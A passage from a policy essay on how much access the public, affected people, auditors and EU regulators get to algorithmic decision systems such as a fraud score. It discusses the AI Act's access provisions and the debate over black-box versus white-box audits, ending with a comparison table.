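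De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should get full access. Publishing the training data would expose people's private lives, although people should be able to inspect their own entries. Publishing the model would help people game it. Companies could in principle make their models public and still compete, as some do with open-source software, but few are willing, so inspectors bound to secrecy are a realistic compromise. People affected by a decision would still get an explanation of it, and de Laat wants models that experts and laypeople can understand, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

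These arguments justify less secrecy than they seem to. Privacy is a reason to withhold the 8,000 files, but not the fact that investigators had chosen those households on suspicion. Gaming is a risk only under the conditions that Cofone and Strandburg list. De Laat also suggests that secrecy could prevent stigma when a model counts a characteristic such as race or religion, but it would hide the use of that characteristic from the people with the best reason to object. He mentions two better options, leaving such characteristics out or correcting for their effect during training.

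### What European authorities may see

The AI Act adopts much of this plan. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) describes it as a form of "qualified transparency", Pasquale's term for full access by trusted bodies that must keep what they learn confidential. The most powerful of these bodies are the national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law.

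Article 74 gives such an authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. The documentation includes the reasons for the design, which the software company needn't give the city. If tests and documents don't establish whether the system complies, the authority can demand the source code. It can also inspect premises without warning, and restrict a system or take it off the market. Trade secrecy is not a ground for refusing, but Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect the secrets.

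Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen, access to the documentation. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organize tests.

In principle, a regulator could discover both the fraud score's doubtful training records and the company's reasons for using them. Söderlund doubts this will happen often enough. Providers of such systems mostly assess their own compliance, so discovery depends on whether an authority later decides to investigate. Some scholars she cites want independent checks or licenses before such systems go into use. Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that there aren't yet enough qualified inspectors, and that the Commission has the power to require outside checks later.

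The authorities may be short of staff and money as well. Söderlund notes that the bodies enforcing the GDPR are underfunded and that over 60% of EU companies have trouble filling specialist technical jobs. Some governments might also keep enforcement weak to attract AI companies. In any case, little will happen before the providers' duties begin in December 2027.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check regulators' decisions. Söderlund recounts Pasquale's criticism of the US Federal Trade Commission, which had examined whether Google favored its own services in search results. The agency dropped the matter despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017. The American decision may have been right, but outsiders had no way to judge it. An authority that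 clears the fraud score could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and the score's target and error rates, and keeping only the code and personal data secret.

### How much an auditor needs to see

An auditor without an authority's legal powers depends on what the company agrees to show. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues compare three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, which makes it possible to search for failures more efficiently, study their causes and try retraining the model. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, covers the training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

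Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss failures, mislead auditors about why a system behaves as it does, and give little help in fixing it. They think secure facilities, restricted remote access and contracts can keep the risk of leaks small. They also want auditors to state what access they had, since finding no problems is weaker evidence when the auditor saw little of the system.

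Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the advantages of black-box access, which protects trade secrets and is easier to standardize. They treat it as the minimum and would let further access depend on what the auditor must prove. This is a sensible way to settle most of the disagreement. An auditor could show with black-box access that the woman's score falls to 0.55 without her moves, but would need the training records to show that the city's investigators had confused mistakes with fraud. For a model made of decision trees, those records would probably be more useful than a closer look at the trees.

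Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to work out how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Wright and colleagues report that employers and their auditors typically can't examine the vendor's model or training data. As a result, auditors might find an unequal selection rate but seldom its cause. Many audits also lacked reliable records of who had applied and who had advanced, which access to the model would not have supplied.

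The table sets out what each audience would need in order to act, and what the law currently gives it.

| Audience | Information needed | Power to act | Current legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and its elected council | What the system predicts, its errors, and the reasons for its threshold | Vote, protest, or refuse to fund the system | Employers' audit summaries in New York; an EU database once the high-risk rules apply |
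| The person affected | That a score exists, the data behind it, and reasons she can check | Correct the data, complain or appeal | GDPR rights now; AI Act notice and explanation probably from December 2027 |
| An auditor whom the company or employer hires | Records of real decisions, the model, and how the company built it | Report problems, but not order changes | Whatever the client and vendor allow; New York's rules don't specify it |
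| A fundamental rights body in the EU | Design documents and results for different groups | Use its existing legal powers; request tests | The AI Act documentation |
| A market surveillance authority in the EU | Design documents, training data and test results | Demand corrections, restrict the system or withdraw it | All of these, and the source code as a last resort |
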